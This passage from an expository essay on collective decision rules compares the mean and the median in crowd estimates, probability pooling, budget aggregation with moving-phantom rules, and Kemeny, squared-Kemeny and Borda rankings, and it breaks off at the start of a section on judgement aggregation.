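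The blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* records a quarrel over the story a century later. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* had given the mean as the crowd's guess, and David Levy and Sandra Peart objected that Galton never calculated a mean. They had missed Galton's reply to Hooker, which gave the mean, and they apologised for the error. But they still maintained that Galton had defended only the median as the voice of the people.

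Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different tasks. The mean was the better estimate of this ox's weight, but Galton's case for the median was about votes.

### When is the mean the better estimate?

One ox cannot show which formula is more accurate in general, because that depends on the pattern of people's errors. If the errors are independent and spread symmetrically around the truth, both formulas usually get closer to the truth as the group grows. If the errors follow a bell curve, a large group needs about 57% more people to be as accurate with the median as with the mean. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, a large group needs about twice as many people to be as accurate with the mean as with the median.

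Guesses at large quantities are often lopsided, since they can't fall below zero but can be far too high. *Crowd control* notes that people tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude, so the logarithms of their guesses are much more symmetrical than the guesses. Suppose the true number is 1,000 and three people guess 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The median is exactly right, but the mean is 3,700. In the guesses about the ox, by contrast, the low ones were further off than the high ones, so the mean was below the median.

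Neither the median nor the mean can remove an error that most people share. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a study in which the average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, close to the true 324. But the average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the true 134. Stafford suspects that people counted only the famous ones they could remember.

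A group that knows its bias can correct for it. If 70% of people usually guess too low, the guess 70% of the way up from the lowest will be a better estimate than the median. Dietrich and List call this a quantile rule. Applying the same correction to ideal budgets would just give more power to the members who want to spend more.

Both formulas also come with a guarantee. The median is always at least as accurate as half of the guesses, because if the truth is above the median, everyone below the median is further away from it. For the mean, we can reuse the formula for squared distances, Q(*x*) = Q(*m*) + 9(*x* − *m*)², with the truth as *x*. Dividing by nine and rearranging gives

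squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

The mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and the median is always at least as accurate as half of the members. Both guarantees hold even if every guess is terrible, so we learn little from hearing that a crowd's median beat half of its members.

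### How accurate are crowds?

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) compared the median and the mean in 15,455 forecasting contests. In each contest, a panel of economists, 35 on average, predicted one economic indicator for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The median beat the mean in 50.4% of contests.

| Forecast | Average error |
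|---|---|
| Best forecaster in each contest | 15% |
| Median | 19% |
| Mean | 20% |
| Forecaster picked at random | 22% |
| Standard statistical model | 31% |

The crowd was only slightly better than a random member. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that crowds probably owe their reputation to people retelling the successes. The best forecaster did better than the crowd, but nobody can tell who that will be until the result is known.

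Crowds are also more consistent than individuals. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected over 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. They used the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular answer for the rest. On a single question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over all 20 questions on a topic, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals, because even the best of them sometimes did badly.

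The median can also do worse than the mean. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had crowd workers rate the truthfulness of statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The mean rating matched the professionals' assessments best, and the median did worst. This may be because the median of ratings on a short scale can take only a few values, so it hides small differences between statements.

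More elaborate formulas sometimes help. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, asked 129 research teams for methods of combining forecasts. They tested the methods for six months on 1,182 people's forecasts about economics, politics, climate and sports. The largest gains over the mean and median were in politics and climate. In those two fields, methods that used past results, for example to measure each forecaster's earlier errors, were more accurate. No other feature consistently explained why some methods did better. A committee cannot improve its budget this way, because there is no correct amount against which to measure its members' past preferences.

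### Pooling probabilities

Suppose two engineers estimate the chance that an old bridge will fail this winter. One says 1% and the other says 50%. Linear pooling takes the mean, 25.5%.

Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities of failure and takes the square root, then does the same for the probabilities that the bridge will stand. It then scales the two results so that they add up to 100%:

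√(0.01 × 0.5) = 0.071 and √(0.99 × 0.5) = 0.704

0.071 / (0.071 + 0.704) = 0.091, or 9.1%

This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The engineers' odds of failure are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 10.

Geometric pooling has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that is nine times as likely to appear in a bridge that is about to fail as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, each engineer should multiply their odds of failure by nine, which raises their probabilities to 8.3% and 90%.

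| | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crack | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Pool first, then update | 75.5% | 47.5% |
| Update first, then pool | 49.2% | 47.5% |

With geometric pooling, the order makes no difference. With linear pooling, the committee's answer depends on whether it met before or after the inspection.

But linear pooling gives the same answer however we divide up the other possibilities. Suppose we ask the engineers to give separate probabilities for the bridge standing undamaged and for it standing but needing repairs. The first gives these 98% and 1%, and the second gives them 1% and 49%. Neither has changed their estimate of failure, so the linear pool is still 25.5%. If we apply geometric pooling to all three outcomes, the probability of failure rises from 9.1% to 29.5%. Geometric pooling also gives 0% if any one person reports 0%, whatever the others think.

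The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, citing two large evaluations in which it beat both the mean and the median of the probabilities. But no formula is right for every case, because the numbers don't show what the engineers know. If the second engineer said 50% only because they knew nothing about the bridge, the committee should use the first engineer's 1%.

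Suppose instead that two members want to spend 1% and 50% of a budget on the bridge. The mean, 25.5%, is an obvious compromise. The argument for 9.1% relied on Bayes' rule, which has nothing to do with dividing a budget.

### Wishes that depend on beliefs

Real budgets often involve both tasks. Suppose all nine members of the two-camp committee have the same values. They would all spend 90 on a new bridge if the old one had more than a 30% chance of being unsafe, and 10 on patching it otherwise. Five members think the chance is 20% and four think it is 90%, so their ideal points are 10 and 90.

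As before, the mean would pay for only half a bridge. Since the members disagree only about the facts, it makes more sense to combine their probabilities first. Linear pooling gives 51% and geometric pooling gives 55%, so either way they should build the new bridge. The median probability is 20%, which would mean patching the old one. The choice of formula still matters, but the committee would do better to pay for an inspection. An inspection would not help if the two camps agreed about the facts and disagreed about how much risk to accept.

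### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even unanimous agreement can be misleading when beliefs and values are mixed together. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines that an international organisation could pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and its fast-growing neighbour. One group supports the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many people and products that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that. The other group values the old way of life and supports the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience.

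Everyone wants the bridge, but one of the groups would probably oppose it if they all knew what it would do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build. His argument contradicts the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure of winning. The duel is then worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. But they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. Each would fight only if he thought his chance was above five sixths, so no single belief about who will win would lead both to fight.

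The problem is more general than these examples. Suppose we want a group to choose like a rational individual, by weighing the value of each outcome by its probability, and also to follow every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle). Mongin reports a theorem that, when members differ in both beliefs and values, the group can meet both conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, it can't meet both.

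### Should beliefs and values be combined separately?

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this result by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its beliefs are a weighted average, or linear pool, of the members' beliefs. With equal weights, the group thinks each gentleman has a 50% chance of winning. The members' values average −2 whichever gentleman wins, so the group prefers no duel.

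Beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and this is the main argument for treating the two separately. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out that people commonly approve of trade between those who like different things. But if two people trade because they expect different things to happen, at least one of them may be mistaken. Gilboa and his coauthors would therefore count a unanimous preference only if there is some belief that everyone could share and still have that preference.

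One objection is that agreement about probabilities can be spurious too. In one version of Mongin's urn example, 90% of the balls are black and the rest are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both have drawn white. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other drew black, so they agree that the colours probably differ, and linear and geometric pooling both give 90%. But someone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, because a person who had drawn black would have said that the colours probably matched. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". The remedy is to share the evidence before pooling the probabilities.

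Linear pooling also brings back the problem with updating, so a group that follows the 2004 proposal may change its plans depending on when it pools its beliefs. And shared beliefs don't always remove the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that when people consider a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, a version of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes, even if everyone has the same set.

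A more political objection is that separate aggregation can overrule something every member wants. If all nine members vote for a bridge, it is unclear who has the authority to tell them that their reasons conflict. Mongin distinguishes preferring something from deciding on it, and does not think spurious unanimity undermines the authority of democratic decisions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise argue only that society can't cite the gentlemen's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that it should stop the duel. These positions answer the objection for an outside funder or adviser, but they help a committee making its own decision less.

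Separating the two tasks doesn't prevent exaggeration either. A member who badly wants a new bridge could report a 99% chance that the old one is unsafe. The best protection is to get the probability from someone with no stake in the budget and ask the members only how much risk they would accept.

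## Several issues at once

So far the committee has had only one number to settle. Suppose instead that three members must divide 100 thousand pounds among a library, a park and a swimming pool, and each wants all the money to go to a different project. The members' figures for the library, in thousands of pounds, are 100, 0 and 0, so the median is 0, as it is for the park and the pool. Using the median for each project therefore leaves the whole budget unspent, while the mean gives each project a third of the money.

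The means always add up to 100 because every member's figures do. With two projects, the medians also add up to 100, because members who give more to one give less to the other, so the same member is in the middle for both. With three or more projects, the medians may not add up to 100, because a different member can be in the middle for each.

### Two kinds of median

The coordinate-wise median takes the median on each issue separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the members' ideal points. To find a straight-line distance, we square the gap on each issue, add up the squares and take the square root. With a single issue, both rules give the ordinary median.

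In the three-project example, the geometric median is the equal split, which is 81.6 away from each member's ideal point. The coordinate-wise median, an unspent budget, is 100 away from each. If the members judge budgets by straight-line distance, all three prefer the equal split. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, note that such a unanimous objection to the coordinate-wise median can't arise with two issues and an odd number of members.

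The coordinate-wise median also depends on how the committee defines the issues. Suppose the chair asks how much the pool should get, and then how much more the library should get than the park. The answers are 0, 0 and 100 for the pool, and 100, −100 and 0 for the difference. Both medians are 0, so the library and the park get 50 each and the pool gets nothing. If the chair had asked about the library first, and then about the difference between the park and the pool, the library would have got nothing. The mean is an equal split whichever questions the chair asks.

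Until 1974, the United States Congress voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total was whatever they added up to. A law passed that year required it to vote on the total first. Many people expected this to reduce deficits, but it can also increase them. Suppose three members want 10, 30 and 60 for schools, and 60, 10 and 20 for roads, respectively. If each vote settles on the median, voting item by item gives 30 for schools and 20 for roads, a total of 50. But the totals the members want are 70, 40 and 80, so a vote on the total gives 70.

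Gershkov and his coauthors use this freedom to look for the issues on which majority voting comes closest to the best possible outcome. They judge outcomes by squared distance, which makes the mean the best. On any set of issues, the total squared distance under majority voting is at most twice the minimum, so they call the vote at least 50% efficient. The vote in the two-camp committee is 56% efficient. If a large group's ideal points follow the same fairly regular pattern on two unrelated issues, voting on the total and the difference is at least 88% efficient. But they acknowledge that an agenda setter could also choose the issues out of self-interest.

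### Manipulating the geometric median

The geometric median depends only on distances, so it stays the same if the chair asks about the pool first. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the point where the members' pulls balance if each member pulls towards their own ideal point with the same force, regardless of distance. A camp of five therefore prevails over a camp of four, as with the ordinary median.

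Unlike the ordinary median, the geometric median is not strategyproof. Suppose three members are choosing a point on a map, and one wants a place so far east that their pull is always due east. Three equal pulls balance only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the result must lie on a fixed line through the second member's ideal point, whatever the third member reports. If the third member is honest, the result is generally not the point on that line closest to their ideal point. By reporting a false location, they can move the result to that closest point, which is about 13% nearer to what they want.

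El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that lying can bring the result closer to the liar's ideal point by any factor, however large, if the other members' positions are arranged in the right way. The extreme cases require those positions to fall almost on a single line and the liar's ideal point to be in a very precise place. When there are many voters and their positions are drawn independently from a smooth distribution over at least five issues, the gain is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on the distribution.

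Their proof suggests a danger for polarised groups. A strategic member gains most by reporting a position closer to the line along which the others are most divided. If everyone does this, the reports become more concentrated along that line, which strengthens the incentive to do it again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that members would end up ignoring every issue except the most polarised one, though they have no evidence from real votes. As a partial remedy, they propose a skewed geometric median that weakens the pulls along polarised dimensions.

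The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if members judge results by straight-line distance, because a lie about one issue can only move that issue's median away from the liar's true position. However, its total distance from the members' positions can be larger than the geometric median's. In the three-project example, the totals are 300 and 245, a ratio of 1.22. Earlier work had shown that this ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, for any number of members and issues.

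*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, September 2026) proves that, with three or more members and any number of issues, no anonymous strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median. A rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who submitted which report. A committee that wants a better guarantee therefore has to give up strategyproofness or anonymity. The main step of the proof reduces any rule that could compete with the median to one that picks a fixed place in the order on each issue, such as the second-lowest figure. None of these fixed-place rules does better than picking the middle place.

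Treating members unequally can help a small group. With four members and at least three issues, counting one member's report twice gives a worst-case ratio of 1.41, compared with at least 1.49 for the coordinate-wise median. Jia shows that this advantage disappears as the group grows.

The theorem is a good reason to use the coordinate-wise median for choosing a location. It is a weaker reason to use it for a polarised committee, because the total distance can be small even when a large minority is very far from the result. The theorem also assumes that every point in the space is available, whereas the shares of a fixed budget must add up to the total.

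### Why majority votes can go round in circles

On a single scale, the median beats every other option in a majority vote, but with several issues there is usually no option that does. In the three-project example, a majority prefers each budget in this table to the one above it.

| Library | Park | Pool | Members who prefer it to the budget above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Library and park |
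| 70 | 0 | 30 | Library and pool |
| 0 | 30 | 70 | Park and pool |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Library and park |

After four votes, the committee is back where it started.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if members judge policies by straight-line distance and no policy beats all the others, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that almost everybody dislikes. Norman Schofield extended the result to a broader class of preferences two years later, and it is now known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. Exceptions include a group with one member in the centre and the rest in pairs on exactly opposite sides, but a small change in one member's views can upset that balance.

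The person who decides what comes to a vote can exploit this. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies an agenda setter who can choose each new proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. With three or more policy dimensions, the setter can almost always get their ideal policy or come very close to it. A fixed agenda gives them much less power. McKelvey showed in 1986 that they can then reach only policies near the starting point, and that the reachable policies get closer to it as the voters' ideal points converge.

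Real legislatures seem much less chaotic, as the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1981. One explanation, which Gershkov and colleagues attribute to Kenneth Shepsle, is that legislatures divide complex decisions among committees with separate jurisdictions. Majority voting on each issue then leads to the coordinate-wise median, which is stable as long as nobody can change how the decision is divided into issues.

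### The 64 percent theorem

Another way to stop the cycles is to require more than a bare majority for any change. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proved that a 64% requirement eliminates cycles if the voters' attitudes are similar enough. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) generalized this result and showed that, under the same requirement, no proposal can beat the policy that the mean voter likes best.

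In the simplest case, very many voters judge policies by straight-line distance from their ideal points, and the status quo is the mean of those points. Voters who prefer a given alternative are closer to it than to the mean, so they all lie on one side of a line through the mean (or a plane or its equivalent, if there are more than two issues). The question is therefore how many voters can lie on one side of such a line.

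The answer depends on how the ideal points are distributed. Caplin and Nalebuff require the distribution to be log-concave or to meet one of several similar but weaker conditions. In a log-concave distribution, the density of voters halfway between any two positions is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those positions. Bell curves are log-concave, and so is an even spread over a region without dents or holes. Any line through the mean then leaves at least 1/e of the voters, or about 37%, on each side, so at most about 63.2% can prefer a change, just under 64%.

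A distribution on a single scale can reach this limit. If the number of people falls by the same proportion with every step up the scale, about 63.2% of them want less than the mean.

Two camps with nobody in between violate the condition, since the density halfway between them is zero. Even then, a proposal can't always beat the mean. On the two-camp committee, only five of the nine members (56%) would vote to go from 45.6 to 10. But if 70% of a group wanted 10 and 30% wanted 90, the mean would be 34, and 70% would vote to replace it with 10.

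With several issues, the theorem's guarantee can fail even when the camps are equal in size. In the three-project example, two thirds of the members, more than the theorem's 64%, prefer 50, 50 and 0 to the equal split. With four equal camps, each wanting everything for a different project, three quarters of the members would gain from cutting one project and sharing its money among the others. With ten such camps, nine tenths would gain. Caplin and Nalebuff note that without some restriction on preferences, cycles are possible under any majority requirement short of unanimity.

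The theorem is also a weaker argument for the mean than it may seem, because a 64% requirement protects other positions as well. On a committee of nine, the requirement is six votes, and as we saw, that protects every budget from 10 to 90 on the two-camp committee. It protects the mean only after somebody has adopted it.

### Rules for dividing a budget

When the issues are shares of a fixed sum, the committee needs a rule whose results add up to that sum. Puppe and Rollmann scaled the medians up or down to total 100 in their experiment, but this doesn't work if all the medians are 0.

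*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) solves this with phantom votes that move. The method adds *n* + 1 phantoms to the *n* members' votes on each project. All the phantoms start at 0, so every median is 0. The phantoms then rise in the same way for every project until the medians add up to 100.

The phantoms can rise in many different patterns. In the independent markets rule, they stay evenly spaced, so with three members they are at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*. In the three-project example, the votes for the library are 100, 0 and 0. Together with the phantoms, they make seven numbers:

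0, 0, 0, *t*, 2*t*, 3*t*, 100

The middle number is *t*. The calculation is the same for the park and the pool, so the medians add up to 3*t*, and the phantoms stop when *t* is 33.3. Each project gets a third of the money.

If the pool's supporter switches to the library, the library's votes become 100, 100 and 0, so its median is 2*t*. The park's median is *t* and the pool's is 0. The total is again 3*t*, so the library gets 66.7 and the park gets 33.3. Whenever each member wants all the money to go to one project, the independent markets rule divides it in proportion to the number of supporters each project has.

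Freeman and colleagues prove that every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof if members judge a budget by adding up its gaps from their ideal budget. If a member lies while the phantoms stay still, the lie can only push each project's median away from what the member wants. If the medians no longer add up to 100, the phantoms must move to correct the total. This may bring some projects back towards the member's ideal, but the correction is never larger than the damage the lie has done.

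The proof doesn't hold for straight-line distance. Suppose one member wants a budget of 20, 60 and 20, and another wants 0, 50 and 50. The independent markets rule gives 20, 50 and 30. If the first member instead reports 30, 50 and 20, the result is 25, 50 and 25. The gaps from their ideal budget still add up to 20, but the straight-line distance falls from 14.1 to 12.2.

If the phantoms rise from 0 to 100 one at a time, the rule gives the budget with the smallest total of gaps, or the most equal of these if several tie. In the three-project example, this is an equal split. But if a fourth member joins and also wants everything for the library, the library gets all 100, although only half the members support it. Independent markets would give the library 50 and the other two projects 25 each.

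Freeman and colleagues show that the rule that chooses the smallest total is the only moving-phantom rule that is always efficient. A committee that uses moving-phantom rules must therefore choose between efficiency and proportionality. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found strategyproof rules that don't use moving phantoms. But they also proved that the known limits on how close moving-phantom rules are guaranteed to get to a fair division apply to any rule that is strategyproof, varies smoothly with the votes, and treats all members and all projects alike.

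### What each rule gives up

*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) tested eight rules against ten properties. The table shows the results for four of the rules and six of the properties. A "no" means the rule fails the property for at least some committees.

| Property | Mean | Scaled medians | Smallest total of gaps | Independent markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can gain by lying | No | No | Yes | Yes |
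| No other budget helps one member without hurting another | No | No | Yes | No |
| A project gets the share that all members agree on | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shares match support if each member backs one project | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A project's share depends only on the votes for that project | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nobody does better by not voting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No column has a "yes" in all of the first, second and fourth rows. Elkind and colleagues cite a theorem by Brandt and others that no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and proportional in this sense when members judge budgets by adding up the gaps.

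The mean has eight of the ten properties, the most of any rule tested, but it can be inefficient. Suppose three members want 0, 50 and 50; 50, 50 and 0; and 0, 0 and 100 on three issues. The mean is 16.7, 33.3 and 50. Switching to 0, 50 and 50 would give the first member exactly what they want and leave the other two no worse off, since each one's gaps across the three issues would still add up to 100.

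Independent markets can produce odder results. Suppose one member wants to give three projects 80, 20 and 0, and another wants 80, 0 and 20. The rule gives 60, 20 and 20, even though both members wanted 80 for the first project. The mean gives 80, 10 and 10. So does a variant of independent markets that keeps the highest phantom at 100 throughout, and this variant is still strategyproof and proportional. Elkind and colleagues say it is unclear whether members could sometimes do better under the variant by not voting.

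They also prove that, with three or more projects, the mean is the only rule that treats members alike, gives a project the share that all members agree on when they do agree, and makes each project's share depend only on the votes for that project. To see why, suppose one member moves 10 from the park to the pool. The votes for the library haven't changed, so its share can't change either, and the pool must gain exactly what the park loses. This must hold however the other members vote on the park and the pool, so a change of 10 must always have the same effect. Under the median, the same change can have no effect or a large one.

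The importance of that last property is debatable. It ensures that a project doesn't lose money just because members changed their minds about other projects, which its supporters could reasonably resent. But a fixed budget forces projects to compete, so it isn't obvious that votes for the park should have no effect on the pool's funding.

Elkind et al. suggest that strategyproofness matters less at a large conference, where attendees can't easily predict one another's votes, than in a family or a small organisation, where people know each other well. But people who know each other well may also have less room to exaggerate, and the mean is much easier to explain to them than moving phantoms. If votes are secret and a lot of money is at stake, the independent markets mechanism with the highest phantom fixed at 100 looks like a better choice than the mean.

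## Rankings and yes/no judgements

Budgets consist of one or more numbers, but a group may instead have to rank options. Suppose ten members must rank three projects, a, b and c. Six want the order abc, with a first, and four want the reverse, cba. We can't average these rankings by adding them up and dividing by ten, but we can also define the mean and the median by distance. The median is the position with the smallest total distance to the members' positions, and the mean is the one with the smallest total squared distance. Both definitions work for rankings if we can measure how far apart two rankings are.

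The usual measure of distance between two rankings is the swap distance, which is the number of pairs of options that they order differently. The rankings abc and bac differ only in the order of a and b, so they are 1 apart, while abc and cba differ on all three pairs and are 3 apart. For yes/no judgements, the distance is the number of propositions on which two people disagree.

### Kemeny's two rankings

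In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed both a median ranking, with the smallest total swap distance, and a mean ranking, with the smallest total squared swap distance. He left open which was better. The two methods give different rankings for the ten members.

| Group ranking | Swaps from the six | Swaps from the four | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
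| bac or acb | 1 | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| bca or cab | 2 | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| cba | 3 | 0 | 18 | 54 |

The median ranking is abc, which is the six's own ranking and the reverse of the four's. The mean ranking is a tie between bac and acb, each of which agrees with the six on two pairs and with the four on one. The tie matters if there is only enough money for the top project, because bac would fund b, which nobody ranks first, while acb would fund a.

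The median ranking became well known as Kemeny's rule, partly because of a theorem in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977). The paper proves that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats all options alike, respects majority votes between pairs in a sense suggested by Condorcet's principle, and is consistent. A rule is consistent if two groups that separately arrive at the same ranking also arrive at it when they vote together.

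The mean ranking got little attention until *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studied it as the "squared Kemeny rule". One of the paper's examples is a website that lets users sort hotels 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. Kemeny's rule would sort the hotels by price alone, because price has more than half the weight. The squared rule also uses the review and location rankings.

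The main theorem of Lederer and colleagues closely resembles the earlier one, but it replaces the condition about majorities with one about groups that submit only two different rankings. In such a group, the result must agree with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's share of the votes, rounded to a whole number of pairs. For the ten members, 60% of three pairs is 1.8, so the result must agree with the six on two pairs. Lederer and colleagues prove that the squared rule is the only rule that meets this condition, treats all options alike, is consistent, and lets a large enough group outweigh any other. For a group with two camps, choosing between Kemeny's rules therefore means deciding whether a camp of 60% should win about 60% of the disputed pairs or all of them.

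With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. Let D be the number of pairs, which is the largest possible distance, and suppose a share α of the members submit the same ranking. If the group adopted that ranking, the average squared distance would be at most (1 − α)D², since only the other members would be any distance from it. If the group's ranking is *d* swaps away from it instead, the average is at least α*d*². The squared rule minimises the average, so

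*d* ≤ D√((1 − α)/α)

A camp of 80% is therefore never more than half the maximum distance from the result. This formula gives no guarantee for a camp of 50% or less. A second bound shows that, when there are many options, the result is never the exact reverse of a ranking that more than a quarter of members share. But with six options, the squared rule can choose the reverse of a ranking that about 17% of members share.

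Kemeny's rule can also let one ranking dominate without a majority of the weight. Lederer and colleagues combined rankings of 25 cities by income per head (weighted 40%), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). The top five under Kemeny's rule were the five richest cities, including Zurich and Dublin, which are among the five least sunny. The squared rule replaced those two with Toronto and Dubai.

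In two simulations, 55% of the rankings were scattered around one order and 45% around its reverse. Kemeny's rule chose the larger camp's central ranking when both camps were equally scattered, but the smaller camp's when that camp was much more tightly packed. The smaller camp can win because Kemeny's rule depends on the vote on each pair. If 70% of the larger camp agree with its central ranking on some pair, and the whole smaller camp disagrees, only 38.5% of all members support the larger camp's order for that pair. This could not happen with budgets, where the median always lies within a camp that has a majority. The squared rule chose a ranking between the camps in both simulations.

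### Is the Borda count a mean?

In 1770, Borda proposed that each voter give no points to the option they rank last, one point to the option they rank second to last, and so on. The option with the most points wins. These scores also matter when developers train AI models on many people's preferences.

Suppose five members of a nine-member committee rank three projects abc and the other four rank them bca. Under the Borda count, project a gets ten points, b gets thirteen and c gets four, so the collective ranking is bac. Kemeny's rule gives abc, because a majority chose that ranking. The Borda count behaves like a mean here because it takes into account that the five rank b second while the four rank a last.

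Lahaie and Shah (2014), in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*, describe a geometric reason for this when there are three options. The six possible rankings sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, with neighbouring corners one swap apart, and each corner holds one weight for every member who chose that ranking. The Borda ranking is the corner nearest to the centre of gravity.

But the Borda count does not always produce a compromise. With the original six members at abc and four at cba, a gets twelve points, b ten and c eight, so the result is abc, the majority's ranking. The centre of gravity is only a fifth of the way from the middle of the hexagon to abc. A committee setting a budget could adopt the average, but this one has to choose a corner, and abc is the nearest.

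We can compare the three rules by the penalty each gives a group ranking that is one, two or three swaps from a member's own. Borda's penalty is the squared straight-line distance between the two rankings on the hexagon.

| Rule, with three options | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Borda | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared Kemeny | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The third swap adds only 1 under Borda but 5 under the squared rule, so sparing the four members a complete reversal gains little under Borda.

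Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, showed that Kemeny's median ranking is also a mean in another sense. Each pair of options gets its own coordinate, +1 for one order and −1 for the other, so each ranking is a corner of a cube (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Kemeny's rule is equivalent to averaging the members' corners and picking the nearest corner that represents a possible ranking. This is because each pair on which two rankings differ adds 2², or 4, to the squared distance between their corners. The total squared distance is four times the total number of swaps, so the same ranking minimises both.

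We learn little from calling a ranking rule a "median" or a "mean" until we know which distance it uses. Lahaie and Shah note that the space is only a tool for understanding voting rules and has no meaning of its own. The members care about whether a majority camp gets its whole ranking, and by that test Kemeny's rule behaves like a median.

Kemeny's rule also gives members less reason to exaggerate. Suppose that five members want abc and four want bac. All three rules choose abc if everyone is honest. If one of the four falsely reports bca, pushing a to the bottom, the squared rule switches to bac, the liar's true preference. Under the Borda count, one such lie produces a tie between a and b, and two give b the win. Kemeny's rule stays with abc. It is not fully strategyproof, but Lederer and colleagues report that, unlike the squared rule, it meets a weaker condition that no lie can move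 the result to a ranking between the honest result and the liar's own.

Replacing the centre of gravity with the geometric median also makes the Borda count behave more like a median. Zwicker, in *The Role of the Mean and of the Median in Social Choice*, found that a majority who rank the options similarly then get their ranking, but that the rule is no longer consistent. In *A voting rule based on the spatial median*, Zwicker (2007) reports that the new rule also appears to be less open to manipulation than the ordinary Borda count and to produce fewer ties.

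### When majorities contradict one another

Kemeny's rule is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Monjardet's *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics* gives an example in which three voters rank four candidates cbad, two rank them badc and two rank them adcb. Majorities prefer b to a, a to d, d to c, and c to b, so any ranking must overrule at least one majority.

Kemeny's rule chooses cbad, which overrules the majorities for d over c and for a over c, both four votes to three. The next best ranking, badc, overrules only the majority for c over b, but by five votes to two that majority is larger. Adding up the votes that support each pair in a ranking gives 28 for cbad and 27 for badc. Monjardet follows two earlier scholars in reading Kemeny's rule as Condorcet's own solution. Condorcet thought there was a true order of merit. If every voter is equally likely to judge any pair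 correctly, with a probability above one half, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be that order.

Yes/no judgements can conflict in the same way. Suppose a defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges disagree about the facts.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
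| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's votes are consistent, but the majority votes contradict one another. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the general problem is known as the discursive dilemma. Monjardet notes that Condorcet published an example two centuries before the problem was rediscovered. The court can vote on the two premises and derive the verdict, or vote only on the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that these procedures can give opposite results.

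The two-camp committee faced the same problem over the bridge. Six of the nine members thought it was unsafe and seven thought traffic would grow, but only the four who accepted both claims wanted to build. To hold consistent views as a group, the committee must overrule the majority on one of the two claims or on whether to build.

### The median rule for judgements

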